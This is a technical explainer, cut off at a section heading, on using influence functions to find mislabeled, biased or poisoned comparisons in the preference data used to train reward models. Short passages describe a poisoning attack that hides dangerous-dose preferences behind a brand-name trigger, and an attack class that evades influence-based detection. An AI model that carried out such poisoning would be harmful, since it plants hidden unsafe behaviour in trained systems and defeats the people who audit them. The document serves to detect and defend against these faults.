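# Influence Analysis of Corrupted and Biased Preference Data in Reward Modeling

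## Human comparisons, reward models and faulty labels

Influence analysis of preference data is a family of methods for estimating which human judgments shaped a reward model and which made it worse. A reward model is a neural network that gives an AI system's response a single score for how much people would prefer it. Developers train it on comparisons, each with a prompt, two responses and a label marking one response as better. They then use the scores to train chatbots, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some of the labels are wrong, and some come from people who favor flattery or long answers. A dataset can hold more than a hundred thousand labels, far too many to recheck by hand, so influence scores are meant to help people choose which to check first.

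### From a choice to a score

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected comparisons for its early assistants. Crowdworkers chatted with a model about any text-based task, saw two candidate replies at each turn and picked the more helpful and honest one. The interface also recorded how strong the preference was, but Bai and colleagues dropped the weakest preferences and counted all the others equally. Other projects ask for a rating of each response and build the pairs afterwards. With either method, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, the chosen response is only better than the other one, and both may be correct or both wrong.

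An ordinary language model ends in a layer that turns its internal state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To make a reward model, developers replace that layer with a linear layer that has one output. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes doing this to a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. The network reads the prompt and the response together and has processed the whole text by the final token. The new layer usually takes its input from that token, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

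Training works on the reward margin Δ, the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, assumes that a person prefers the first response with probability

σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)).

The loss for one comparison is −log σ(Δ), the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the label. At a margin Δ of 0, that probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss is 0.13 at a margin of 2 and 2.13 at a margin of −2, where the model ranks the pair against the label. The slope of the loss with respect to Δ is −σ(−Δ), which is about −0.12 at a margin of 2 and −0.88 at −2. The loss gradient with respect to the margin is therefore largest for comparisons that the model ranks against their labels, and these often include mislabeled ones.

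The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) note in *HelpSteer2* that adding any function of the prompt to the scores leaves the loss unchanged, so a score of 3 has no meaning on its own. For the same reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, treats reward modeling as logistic regression on reward differences and recommends judging the reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and the behavior it leads to.

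In the next stage, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty usually keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting point. Best-of-N selection avoids the compute needed for reinforcement learning by generating N responses and keeping the one with the highest score. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. People judged only the original comparisons, so reinforcement learning and best-of-N selection both rely on the reward model to predict how people would judge new responses. Bai and colleagues found that these predictions became unreliable as training pushed toward much higher scores.

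### The datasets

Five public datasets recur in research on faulty labels. Anthropic-HH, also called HH-RLHF, contains the comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected. Roughly 118,000 are about helpfulness, and 44,000 come from sessions in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful answers and marked the more harmful answer in each pair. OpenAI's TL;DR pairs two summaries of the same Reddit post.

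NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 is smaller and more carefully made. It has 10,681 prompts with two responses each, and at least three annotators rated every response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Wang and colleagues discarded about half of all annotations. Researchers who need comparisons can treat the response with the higher helpfulness rating as the chosen one.

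In UltraFeedback, the labeler is a language model, GPT-4, which rated several answers to each prompt. According to Lambert, the usual practice is to treat the top-rated answer as chosen and a random lower-rated one as rejected. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors type a prompt, read replies from two models and vote, with a tie as one option. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* merges two Chatbot Arena releases and keeps 155,577 votes after removing ties and longer conversations.

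### Four faults

A random flip occurs when, for example, a labeler prefers the first of two summaries but clicks on the second. This is the easiest fault to imitate, and *PLC-DPO* (2026) does so by swapping chosen and rejected responses at rates from 5% to 30%. If people would prefer a response 95% of the time and a fifth of the labels are flipped, it will be labeled as preferred 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 77% of the time. The best-fitting reward margin falls from 2.9 to 1.2 but stays positive. Below a flip rate of one half, random flips should therefore mostly shrink the gaps between scores and leave their order unchanged.

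Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found roughly that pattern with reward models trained on Anthropic-HH. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, while halving the average margin took 16% for the smaller of two models and 33% for the larger. Flipping labels also had a side effect that does not follow from the arithmetic. The correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them flipped, so a model that had learned nothing about quality still preferred long answers.

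A biased labeler is a different problem, because the errors all push in one direction and collecting more of their labels does not average them out. In a pair adapted from Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, a user asks about the health benefits of exercise. One response lists what research has found, and the other opens by praising the user's insightful question. A labeler who enjoys the compliment picks the second, and will tend to do so again on similar pairs. Such errors need not come from a fixed trait. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the possibility that the same person labels differently as their state changes during the work. Some errors also come from a lack of checking. Bai and colleagues noticed that their crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work.

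In deliberate poisoning, someone mislabels comparisons to make the model wrong. For example, an annotator could label honestly except when a prompt mentions a certain brand of medicine, and then mark the answer with the dangerous dose as better. There may be very few bad labels, and overall accuracy may look fine. The attacker also chooses which comparisons to mislabel, whereas random errors occur by chance.

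The last fault arises without any labeling mistakes. Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a shirt. One response is a single line, and the other gives the steps and a warning about bleach. An honest labeler picks the longer one because it is better. Wang and colleagues observe that longer responses tend to be more helpful, so after thousands of such comparisons a reward model can lower its loss partly by giving longer responses higher scores. Rechecking the data would not reveal this fault, because a second labeler would confirm every label.

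Bharadwaj and colleagues measured how far reward models rely on such shortcuts. They rewrote responses to increase one feature (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while keeping the rest about the same. Averaged over the five features, the correlation between the feature and human choices was −0.12, while its correlation with a reward model's choices was +0.36. The skews in the training data could be slight. Where only one of two responses used jargon, people had chosen that one 54.4% of the time. This suggests that a weak regularity is enough to produce a shortcut, though it does not prove that honest labels caused it, since the same data surely contain some biased ones. Without correcting any existing labels, the researchers added comparisons in which the rejected response carries the feature, which cut the reward models' disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%.

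### How common label noise is

The standard estimate is that 20 to 40% of preference pairs are noisy. It comes from *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), and later work repeats it, including *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025). The range summarizes earlier papers that measured disagreement with some reference. One compared crowdworkers with experts, and others compared AI labelers or reward models with human labels.

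The rate at which labelers disagree can overstate how often they make mistakes. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that OpenAI's labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and the TL;DR researchers agreed among themselves 73% of the time. If every pair had one right answer and two labelers made independent mistakes equally often, 73% agreement would mean that each was wrong about 16% of the time, although they disagreed 27% of the time. Where tastes legitimately differ, the share of mistakes is lower still.

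Audits from 2025 and 2026 give different figures for faulty labels, largely because they count different things. *RLTHF* (2025) reports how many pairs a trained model ranked in the opposite order from their labels. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran Cleanlab, a program that automatically flags probable labeling errors. Wu had 50 online participants relabel Anthropic-HH pairs. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who contradicted themselves by giving the same or very similar material scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale.

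| Who disagreed with the label | Data | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's researchers (Bai and colleagues) | Anthropic-HH | about 37% |
| New participants (Wu) | Anthropic-HH | 43.9% |
| A trained model (*RLTHF*) | Anthropic-HH | 25% |
| A trained model (*RLTHF*) | TL;DR | 20% |
| Cleanlab (Pan and colleagues) | Anthropic-HH | 39.0% |
| Cleanlab (Pan and colleagues) | UltraFeedback | 6.1% |
| Cleanlab (Pan and colleagues) | HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2 | 3.6% |
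| The same person (Ghafouri and colleagues) | PRISM, ratings of chatbot replies | 19.9% |
| The same person (Ghafouri and colleagues) | PluriHarms, ratings of harmful prompts | 35.7% |

For Anthropic-HH alone, the figures range from 25% to 44%. The Cleanlab figure deserves the most suspicion. Pan and colleagues count 321,600 samples in that dataset, about twice the number of comparisons, which suggests that Cleanlab assessed each response separately. A rejected response can still be good, so many of the labels it flagged may be correct. Difficult comparisons also inflate the figures. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models on the text of Anthropic-HH, and all scored below 0.74 on a scale (AUC) where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

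The 25% figure has better support, because *RLTHF* also tests the effect of flipping those labels. A language model trained by DPO on the altered data beat its starting point in 55.7% of cases, compared with 51.0% for the original labels, so the flips probably removed more errors than they introduced. For TL;DR the gain was only 0.8 points, too small to conclude much from.

Asking labelers to confirm their own answers would catch fewer errors than one might hope. In another part of Wu's study, participants chose a response and then had to justify their choice, but on some trials the screen showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to notice the swap in 91% of these trials. Ghafouri and colleagues found one annotator who rated the same exchange, "Hello" and a friendly reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, and it is hard to say which rating is wrong.

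Machine labelers can also produce faulty data. UltraFeedback was released with a scoring bug, and according to Wu, the corrected ratings change the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug months later by looking at the data.

Additional label noise does more harm when the labels are already noisy. Gao and colleagues trained language models by DPO on labels with controlled error rates. Below 30% noise, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than ten points; above 40%, it lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. They also found that three types of noise were about equally harmful, including one that put most of the errors on close calls. Wu's results seem to conflict with this last finding. Reversing the 30% of labels with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal, while reversing the 30% with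 the largest margins left it largely intact. This may be because Gao's simulated labelers at worst chose randomly on close calls, whereas Wu made every close call wrong, which is closer to a systematic bias than to noise.

### Influence scores

The direct way to measure how one comparison affects a reward model is to remove it, retrain, and test the new model on a validation set, a small collection of trusted comparisons. Doing this for every comparison in Anthropic-HH would take some 160,000 training runs. An influence score instead uses a single trained model to estimate how the validation loss would change if one training comparison counted slightly more. Comparisons that would raise the loss are called harmful, and those that would lower it are called helpful. A person can then review the comparisons, starting with the most harmful.

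An influence score doesn't show why a comparison ranks where it does. A flipped label and an honest vote for a long answer can both rank near the top, but reversing the label is right only for the first. The scores also depend heavily on who labeled the validation set. If the people who labeled the training data also labeled the validation set, their liking for compliments will tend to make comparisons that favor flattering answers score as helpful.

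## Calculating the influence of one comparison

An influence score uses a derivative to estimate the effect of one comparison without retraining the model. Frank Hampel introduced influence functions in 1974 to study how far a single observation can move an estimate. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to modern machine learning. The derivation is short, and only its last step is specific to preferences.

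### From a weight to a score

Write ℓᵢ(θ) for the loss on training comparison i when the model has parameters θ. Training looks for the parameters θ̂ that minimize the total loss,

J(θ) = ℓ₁(θ) + ℓ₂(θ) + … + ℓₙ(θ),

plus any penalty on large parameters. Every comparison has a weight of 1 in this sum. Now raise the weight of comparison i to 1 + ε, where ε is tiny, and minimize again. At the new minimum θ(ε) the gradient is zero:

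∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇ℓᵢ(θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε and then setting ε to 0 gives

H · dθ/dε + ∇ℓᵢ(θ̂) = 0, so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ̂).

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J at θ̂. The vector −∇ℓᵢ points in the direction that would fit comparison i better. Multiplying by H⁻¹ makes the parameters move less in directions where J curves steeply, because moving them there would greatly increase the loss on the other comparisons.

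A shift in a network's parameters is hard to interpret, so the last step converts it into a change in the validation loss L. By the chain rule,

Iᵢ = dL/dε = −∇L(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ̂).

This is the influence score, Iᵢ. Deleting the comparison means setting ε to −1, so the estimated change in validation loss is −Iᵢ. Koh and Liang average the training losses instead of adding them, which multiplies every score by n but doesn't change their ranking.

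The Hessian matters even in simple models. Koh and Liang trained a classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and estimated each training image's influence on the prediction for a test image of a 7. Without the Hessian, every training 7 looked helpful and every 1 looked harmful. With it, many of the 7s turned out to be harmful, because the classifier treated them as very different from the test image.

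Sign conventions for influence scores differ between papers, and anyone who sorts scores in the wrong direction will review the most helpful comparisons first. Here a positive score marks a harmful comparison and a negative score a helpful one. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias use the same convention, as do Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, leave out the minus sign, so their high scores mark helpful comparisons. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, keep the minus sign but call comparisons with positive scores "negatively-contributing".

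A correctly labeled example can also be harmful. When the classifier trained by Jørgensen and colleagues misclassified a handwritten 4 as a 2, the training images with positive scores were correctly labeled 2s that resembled the 4.

### Inserting the preference loss

The preference loss, −log σ(Δ), has the gradient

∇ℓ = −(1 − σ(Δ)) ∇Δ.

The vector ∇Δ is the direction in parameter space that widens the margin. The factor 1 − σ(Δ) = σ(−Δ) is the probability that the reward model assigns to the opposite label.

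With a single validation comparison v, the score becomes

Iᵢ = −(1 − σ(Δᵥ)) (1 − σ(Δᵢ)) ∇Δᵥᵀ H⁻¹ ∇Δᵢ.

For several validation comparisons, the scores are added together. Min and colleagues use this formula for reward models, and Zhang and colleagues derive a similar one for DPO. The last part of the formula measures whether widening the margin on the training comparison would also widen it on the validation comparison. If it would, the score is negative and the training comparison is helpful. The two probabilities scale the score. A training comparison gets a large score only if the model fits it badly and changing its margin would also change the validation margin. A validation comparison that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin adds almost nothing to the total.

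### Eight comparisons by hand

Suppose a toy reward model scores a response as w₁ × quality + w₂ × length, with both features measured in points. Because the model is linear, ∇Δ is the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's. The model is trained on eight comparisons with a ridge penalty of (w₁² + w₂²)/2, which keeps the weights small. In the first seven, the chosen response is the better one. In comparison 8, the better response was two points higher in quality and one point shorter, but someone swapped the label.

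Minimizing the total loss gives weights of 0.77 for quality and 0.57 for length. With the correct label on comparison 8, the weights would have been 1.33 and 0.17. Flipping one of the eight labels therefore reduces the quality weight by about two fifths and more than triples the length weight.

The Hessian adds up σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)) ∇Δ ∇Δᵀ over the comparisons, plus 1 on each diagonal entry from the penalty. Writing matrices row by row,

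H = [4.30, −0.46; −0.46, 2.35] and H⁻¹ = [0.238, 0.047; 0.047, 0.434].

The first validation comparison has a concise winner, one point better and two points shorter than the loser. The reward model ranks it incorrectly, with a margin of −0.37, so 1 − σ(Δᵥ) is 0.59. For comparison 8, the product (1, −2) H⁻¹ (−2, 1)ᵀ is −1.11 and 1 − σ(Δ) is 0.73, so the score of comparison 8 is −0.59 × 0.73 × (−1.11) = +0.48. The second validation comparison has a verbose winner, one point better and two points longer than the loser. The model ranks it correctly, with a margin of 1.91, so 1 − σ(Δᵥ) is only 0.13.

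| Comparison | Quality difference | Length difference | Δ | 1 − σ(Δ) | Score, concise winner | Score, verbose winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (flipped) | −2 | +1 | −0.97 | 0.73 | +0.476 | −0.023 |
| 5 | +1 | +2 | 1.91 | 0.13 | +0.114 | −0.036 |
| 3 | +1 | +1 | 1.34 | 0.21 | +0.083 | −0.033 |
| 4 | +2 | +1 | 2.11 | 0.11 | +0.034 | −0.022 |
| 1 | +1 | 0 | 0.77 | 0.32 | −0.027 | −0.013 |
| 2 | +2 | 0 | 1.54 | 0.18 | −0.030 | −0.015 |
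| 7 | +2 | −1 | 0.97 | 0.27 | −0.181 | +0.009 |
| 6 | +1 | −1 | 0.20 | 0.45 | −0.257 | +0.034 |

When influence is measured against the concise winner, the flipped comparison is the most harmful by a factor of four. The next three are honest comparisons in which the better response happened to be longer. When influence is measured against the verbose winner, the flipped comparison appears helpful, and the most harmful is comparison 6, an honest comparison in which the better response was shorter.

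Both validation labels are correct, so a validation set can hide a flipped training label without containing any errors. The flipped comparison raises the length weight, which improves the model's fit to the verbose validation comparison. Using both validation comparisons together still gives the flipped comparison the highest score, +0.45, because the model gets the concise comparison wrong, which makes that comparison count for more.

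Min and colleagues conclude that the validation set should be chosen for the fault being investigated. They suggest using comparisons in which the preferred response is concise to detect length bias, and comparisons labeled by experts to bring other labelers closer to experts. How much this choice matters on real data has to be tested, but the formula implies that no validation set can be neutral, because each one defines a direction and the scores measure agreement with it.

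Influence can also be calculated without a separate evaluation set. Koh and Liang scored each training example by its influence on its own loss, which measures how much the model depends on that example to fit it. They flipped 10% of the labels in a set of emails marked as spam or not spam, then simulated a reviewer who checked the emails in order of this self-influence. The reviewer repaired the data faster than one who started with the highest losses or checked at random. In the toy example, the flipped comparison would also stand out, with a self-influence of 0.63 in magnitude, compared with 0.12 for the next largest. But self-influence finds unusual examples, so it would miss a bias that most labelers share, such as a preference for flattering answers, because their biased comparisons are consistent with one another.

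### Checking a score by refitting

The toy model is small enough to retrain. Without comparison 8, the weights become 1.27 and 0.21, and the loss on the concise validation comparison falls from 0.90 to 0.36. That is a drop of 0.54, and the influence score predicted 0.48.

The agreement is partly luck, because one error understates the fall in validation loss and another overstates it. The estimate implied that the validation margin would rise by 0.80, but it rose by 1.22. The score also treats the validation loss as a straight line, although the loss flattens as the margin grows.

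Influence functions often underestimate the effect of removing examples. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, found that this was typical when they compared estimates with actual refits of logistic regression on image, text and audio data. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025) likewise describes influence functions as good at capturing qualitative behavior but often wrong about scale, especially when a model has many parameters relative to its data. They underestimate the effect because H includes the curvature contributed by the deleted example. Removing the example also removes that curvature, so the parameters move further than the estimate based on H.

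For linear models, Rubinstein and Hopkins correct this by dividing the estimated parameter change by 1 − h, where h, the leverage, is the example's own share of the curvature in its direction. Comparison 8 has a leverage of 0.24, which raises the predicted margin change from 0.80 to 1.06, closer to the true 1.22. The correction can also change how comparisons rank, because leverage differs between examples. It is highest for unusual ones, so without the correction an unusual flipped comparison can rank lower than it should. Rubinstein and Hopkins describe a simple class of poisoning attacks that exploit this to escape detection by ordinary influence functions.

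When refitting takes little compute, researchers need not rely on the influence estimate alone. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) use the estimate only to choose which votes to drop from a Bradley–Terry ranking, then recompute the ranking exactly.

### Deleting a comparison or correcting it

A reviewer who finds a wrong label can delete the comparison or swap the label. Swapping replaces the loss at margin Δ with the loss at margin −Δ, and the difference is

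−log σ(−Δ) + log σ(Δ) = log [σ(Δ) / σ(−Δ)] = Δ.

So swapping a label adds exactly Δ to the total training loss, and the gradient of that change is ∇Δ. Deletion subtracts ℓ, and the gradient of that change is (1 − σ(Δ)) ∇Δ. Both point the same way and the rest of the formula is identical, so

estimated effect of relabeling = estimated effect of deletion / (1 − σ(Δ)).

Kong, Shen and Huang (2022) derived this relation for two-class classification in *Resolving Training Biases via Influence-based Data Relabeling*, and preference learning has the same form. *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (2022) applies the same idea of subtracting one example and adding another to ensembles of decision trees, which lack a usable gradient formula of this kind.

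Dividing by 1 − σ(Δ) is the same as multiplying by 1 + e^Δ. At a margin of −3, where the model strongly disagrees with the label, the estimated effect of relabeling is 1.05 times that of deletion. This ratio rises to 2 at a margin of 0, 21 at 3 and 149 at 5.

Deletion scores can miss wrong labels that the model has memorized. Suppose a large reward model has seen a flipped comparison several times and now ranks it as labeled, with a margin Δ of 5. The comparison's gradient is scaled by 1 − σ(Δ), which is only 0.007, so its deletion score is tiny and it appears far down the reviewer's list. If the label were corrected, the margin would be −5 and the gradient would point in the opposite direction, with a scaling factor of 0.993. Kong and colleagues accordingly expect the largest gains from relabeling harmful examples that the model has already learned to fit.

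The toy example suggests that ranking comparisons by the relabeling estimate would be no better. Against the concise validation winner, swapping the label of comparison 5 has an estimated benefit of 0.89, while swapping that of comparison 8 has an estimated benefit of only 0.66. Comparison 5 is labeled correctly, but it gets a high estimate because the model fits it well and its longer winner conflicts with the validation comparison. Memorized errors get high estimates for much the same reasons, as do all well-learned correct labels that conflict with the validation set.

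Correcting comparison 8 and refitting the model lowers the validation loss by 0.58 and restores the quality weight to 1.33. Wrongly reversing comparison 5 instead lowers the loss by almost as much, 0.55, but leaves a quality weight of 0.54 and a length weight of −0.17. The validation loss alone barely distinguishes correcting a label from corrupting one, at least with a single validation comparison, so someone has to read the responses before swapping any labels.

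The refits also show a smaller advantage for relabeling comparison 8, which improves the result 8% more than deleting it, whereas the formula predicts 38% more. Kong and colleagues prove that relabeling harmful examples reduces the test loss more than discarding them, but their proof adds up influence estimates, so the errors in those estimates carry over.

Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, tested relabeling estimates on a larger scale, using ridge-penalized logistic regression on loan data and four text datasets. For each test example, they used the estimates to find a small set of training labels that should change the prediction if reversed, then reversed those labels and retrained. Where the method found such a set, the prediction changed in 51% to 87% of cases, depending on the dataset and the features. Logistic regression is a favorable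 setting for these estimates, so the results are a reason to check any particular estimate by retraining before relying on it.

### Neural networks

The derivation assumed that training had reached a minimum, that J was smooth and strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), and that the change in weight was small. Deleting a comparison always changes its weight by a finite amount, not an infinitesimal one. The toy model satisfies the other assumptions, but a neural reward model does not.

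The second derivative of the preference loss shows where convexity fails:

∇²ℓ = σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)) ∇Δ ∇Δᵀ − (1 − σ(Δ)) ∇²Δ.

The first term never adds downward curvature. The second is zero for a linear reward model, but in a neural network the margin is a curved function of the parameters, so this term can have either sign. Its weight is 1 − σ(Δ), which is largest for the comparisons the model fits worst, often the mislabeled ones. If the loss curves downward in some direction, θ̂ is not a minimum and H⁻¹ no longer describes how a minimum moves. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small constant to the diagonal of H. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias add 0.01 in their reward-model experiments. Damping makes the calculation possible but changes what it estimates, because it acts like a penalty on moving away from the current parameters.

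Whether the scores still predict the effect of retraining depends on how the model is retrained. Koh and Liang reported a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes for a small convolutional network that had not converged. They tested the 100 most influential examples and continued training from the existing parameters. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, deleted randomly chosen examples from the training data of five networks. Correlations between the influence estimates and the actual changes ranged from −0.55 to 0.45 when they retrained from the original initialization, and from −0.28 to 0.51 when they started from the trained parameters. Random examples mostly have tiny effects, which are hard to distinguish from other differences between training runs, so this was a harder test than Koh and Liang's. It is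 also closer to the task of scoring every comparison in a dataset.

Most of the mismatch between the estimate and the result of retraining had three causes. First, a network has many possible end points, and retraining may reach a different one. Second, damping keeps the estimate near the current parameters. Third, developers usually stop training before it converges, so retraining also includes the effect of extra training. Treating the change as linear and solving the equations approximately caused much smaller errors.

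Bae and colleagues then compared the influence scores with a different target, the effect of adjusting the trained network to fit one example worse while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to where they were. The correlations were between 0.81 and 0.99. These results suggest that an influence score for a neural network describes a local adjustment to the existing model and gives rather little information about what a new training run would produce. That is probably enough for finding suspicious labels, but it is weaker support for a forecast that deleting the top 5% of comparisons will improve the next reward model by a given amount. Bae and colleagues found that the errors grew as they removed more data.

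Some theory supports using the scores without convexity. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) note that two runs on the same data give different models, because the initialization and the order of the examples are random. They therefore treat the effect of one example as a shift in the distribution of models that training could produce. They show that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate the result of following an example's effect through every step of a sufficiently long training run.

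Reward models may not be trained for long enough to meet that last condition. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias train theirs for three passes over the data, and Min and colleagues train theirs for four. The distributional view also suggests a check that needs no theory, training the reward model twice with different random seeds to see whether the same comparisons rank highest.

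## The cost for reward models built on large language models

A reward model with two weights has a Hessian with four entries, which is easy to invert by hand. Min and colleagues use Llama-3-8B, a Meta language model with 8 billion parameters, whose full Hessian would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries. Storing them at two bytes each would take 128 million terabytes. Inverting the matrix would take roughly 5 × 10²⁹ operations, or 16 million years on a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second.

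Even the gradients are too large to store. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) point out in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* that one training example's gradient takes 16 GB for a model of this size, so the gradients for 100,000 comparisons would take 1,600 TB.

In practice, researchers calculate a score that takes less computation than the exact one. Min and colleagues train only a small set of added weights, compute gradients only for those weights, compress the gradients, and approximate the inverse Hessian with a method called DataInf. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias also use added weights but handle the Hessian with conjugate gradient, an iterative method.

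### Fewer weights to differentiate

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains small matrices beside them. It adapts a weight matrix W by using W + BA, where B is tall and narrow, A is short and wide, and the narrow dimension is the rank. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, while B and A together have 131,072 at rank 16, which Min and colleagues chose.

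Their gradient for one comparison has 41,947,136 numbers, about 0.5% as many as the full model's gradient. That total matches the number of weights in adapters on all seven weight matrices in each of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers, plus 4,096 weights in the final layer that produces the score.

For a reward model trained this way, leaving out the original weights adds no error. They stay fixed during training, so changing a comparison's weight could not have affected them, and the derivation of the influence score holds with θ standing for the trained weights alone. If the developers instead trained every weight, scores calculated from added adapters would ignore most of the ways in which the comparison could have changed the model.

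The Hessian is still too large. With 42 million weights, it has 1.8 × 10¹⁵ entries, or 7,000 TB at four bytes each. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias use a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, with rank-8 adapters on its attention layers. They report about 1.2 million adapter weights, for which the Hessian would still take up almost 6 TB.

### Solving for one vector

The influence score −∇Lᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ does not require the whole inverse. It requires one vector, x = H⁻¹∇L, which can then be multiplied with every training gradient. Finding x means solving

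(H + λI) x = g,

where g is the validation gradient ∇L and λ is the damping.

Conjugate gradient solves this equation using only products of H with a vector. Such a product doesn't require H to exist anywhere in memory. For a fixed vector p, Hp is the gradient of the single number ∇Jᵀp, so software that can differentiate the loss twice can compute it for a few times the cost of an ordinary gradient. The procedure keeps a residual r, the part of g that the current x does not yet explain, and a search direction p:

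1. Set x to 0, and set both r and p to g.
2. Compute h = (H + λI)p.
3. Set α = rᵀr / pᵀh. Add αp to x and subtract αh from r.
4. Stop if r is close to zero. Otherwise set β to the new rᵀr divided by the old one, replace p with r + βp, and return to step 2.

In the toy example with eight comparisons and the concise validation winner, the first pass gives the flipped comparison a score of +0.55, and the second gives the exact answer, +0.48. With exact arithmetic, the method needs at most one pass per parameter. That many passes would be impractical for a million parameters, but the method usually comes close much sooner. The first pass only rescales g, so stopping there gives the same ranking as gradient similarity, an estimate that takes less compute because it ignores curvature and uses the dot product of the validation and training gradients.

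Fein and Aranguiz-Dias save time by estimating each Hessian-vector product from 20 training comparisons instead of all of them. They draw a new batch on every pass, so the estimated Hessian changes while the method is solving the equation, and the usual guarantee of convergence no longer applies. The method also requires H + λI to be positive definite, which their damping does not guarantee for a neural network.

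The algorithm solves the equation separately for each of 100 validation comparisons, recomputes the training gradients each time and then averages the scores. The score is linear in the validation gradient g, so solving once for the average gradient would give the same averages, apart from solver error, and avoid much of the computation. Separate solutions are useful only for finding out which validation comparison a training comparison harms.

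LiSSA is a less reliable iterative method. It starts from g and repeatedly adds g to (I − H − λI) times the latest result, which converges only if the curvature is not too large. In *DataInf*, Kwon, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested LiSSA on Llama-2-13B-chat. Some runs produced invalid numbers, and after rescaling, LiSSA gave the same results as gradient similarity.

### An average of inverses

DataInf, the method that Kwon and colleagues propose instead, requires no iteration. It first replaces the Hessian with an average built from the training gradients gᵢ = ∇ℓᵢ:

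G = (1/n) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ.

Each gᵢgᵢᵀ is a matrix as large as H, but it has curvature in only one direction, along gᵢ. DataInf then swaps the order of averaging and inverting:

((1/n) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹ ≈ (1/n) Σ (gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹.

The two sides are not equal. The same swap with the numbers 1 and 3 replaces 1/2, the reciprocal of their average, with 2/3, the average of their reciprocals. The advantage is that the Sherman–Morrison formula gives each inverse on the right directly:

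(ggᵀ + λI)⁻¹ = (1/λ) (I − ggᵀ / (λ + gᵀg)).

The original matrix stretches vectors along g by λ + gᵀg and all perpendicular vectors by λ. The right-hand side undoes both. Writing v for the validation gradient and inserting this into the influence score gives, for training comparison k,

Iₖ ≈ −(1/λ) [ vᵀgₖ − (1/n) Σ (vᵀgᵢ)(gᵢᵀgₖ) / (λ + gᵢᵀgᵢ) ].

The first term in the brackets is gradient similarity. The sum subtracts the part of that similarity along directions shared with other training comparisons. The formula now uses only dot products between gradients. Kwon and colleagues apply it to each layer separately and add the results.

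DataInf can avoid storing gradients by going through the data twice. On the first pass, it computes every gradient and adds up the correction in a single vector. On the second, it recomputes each gradient and takes its dot product with that vector.

DataInf's correction can reduce the weight of at most one direction by more than half, even when there are millions of directions. Each matrix gᵢgᵢᵀ / (λ + gᵢᵀgᵢ) reduces the weight of one direction by a fraction less than 1, so the reductions in their average add up to less than 1 over all directions. The true inverse can greatly reduce the weight of thousands of directions at once. DataInf should therefore differ from gradient similarity mainly when many comparisons share a dominant direction, and in how it weights the layers.

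The choice of influence method can matter a great deal. Kwon and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B-chat on ten types of math problem and checked whether training examples of the same type as a test problem ranked as the most helpful. The AUC was 1.00 for DataInf and 0.77 for gradient similarity. On a sentence-editing task, the two methods performed almost the same.

### Why dot products survive compression

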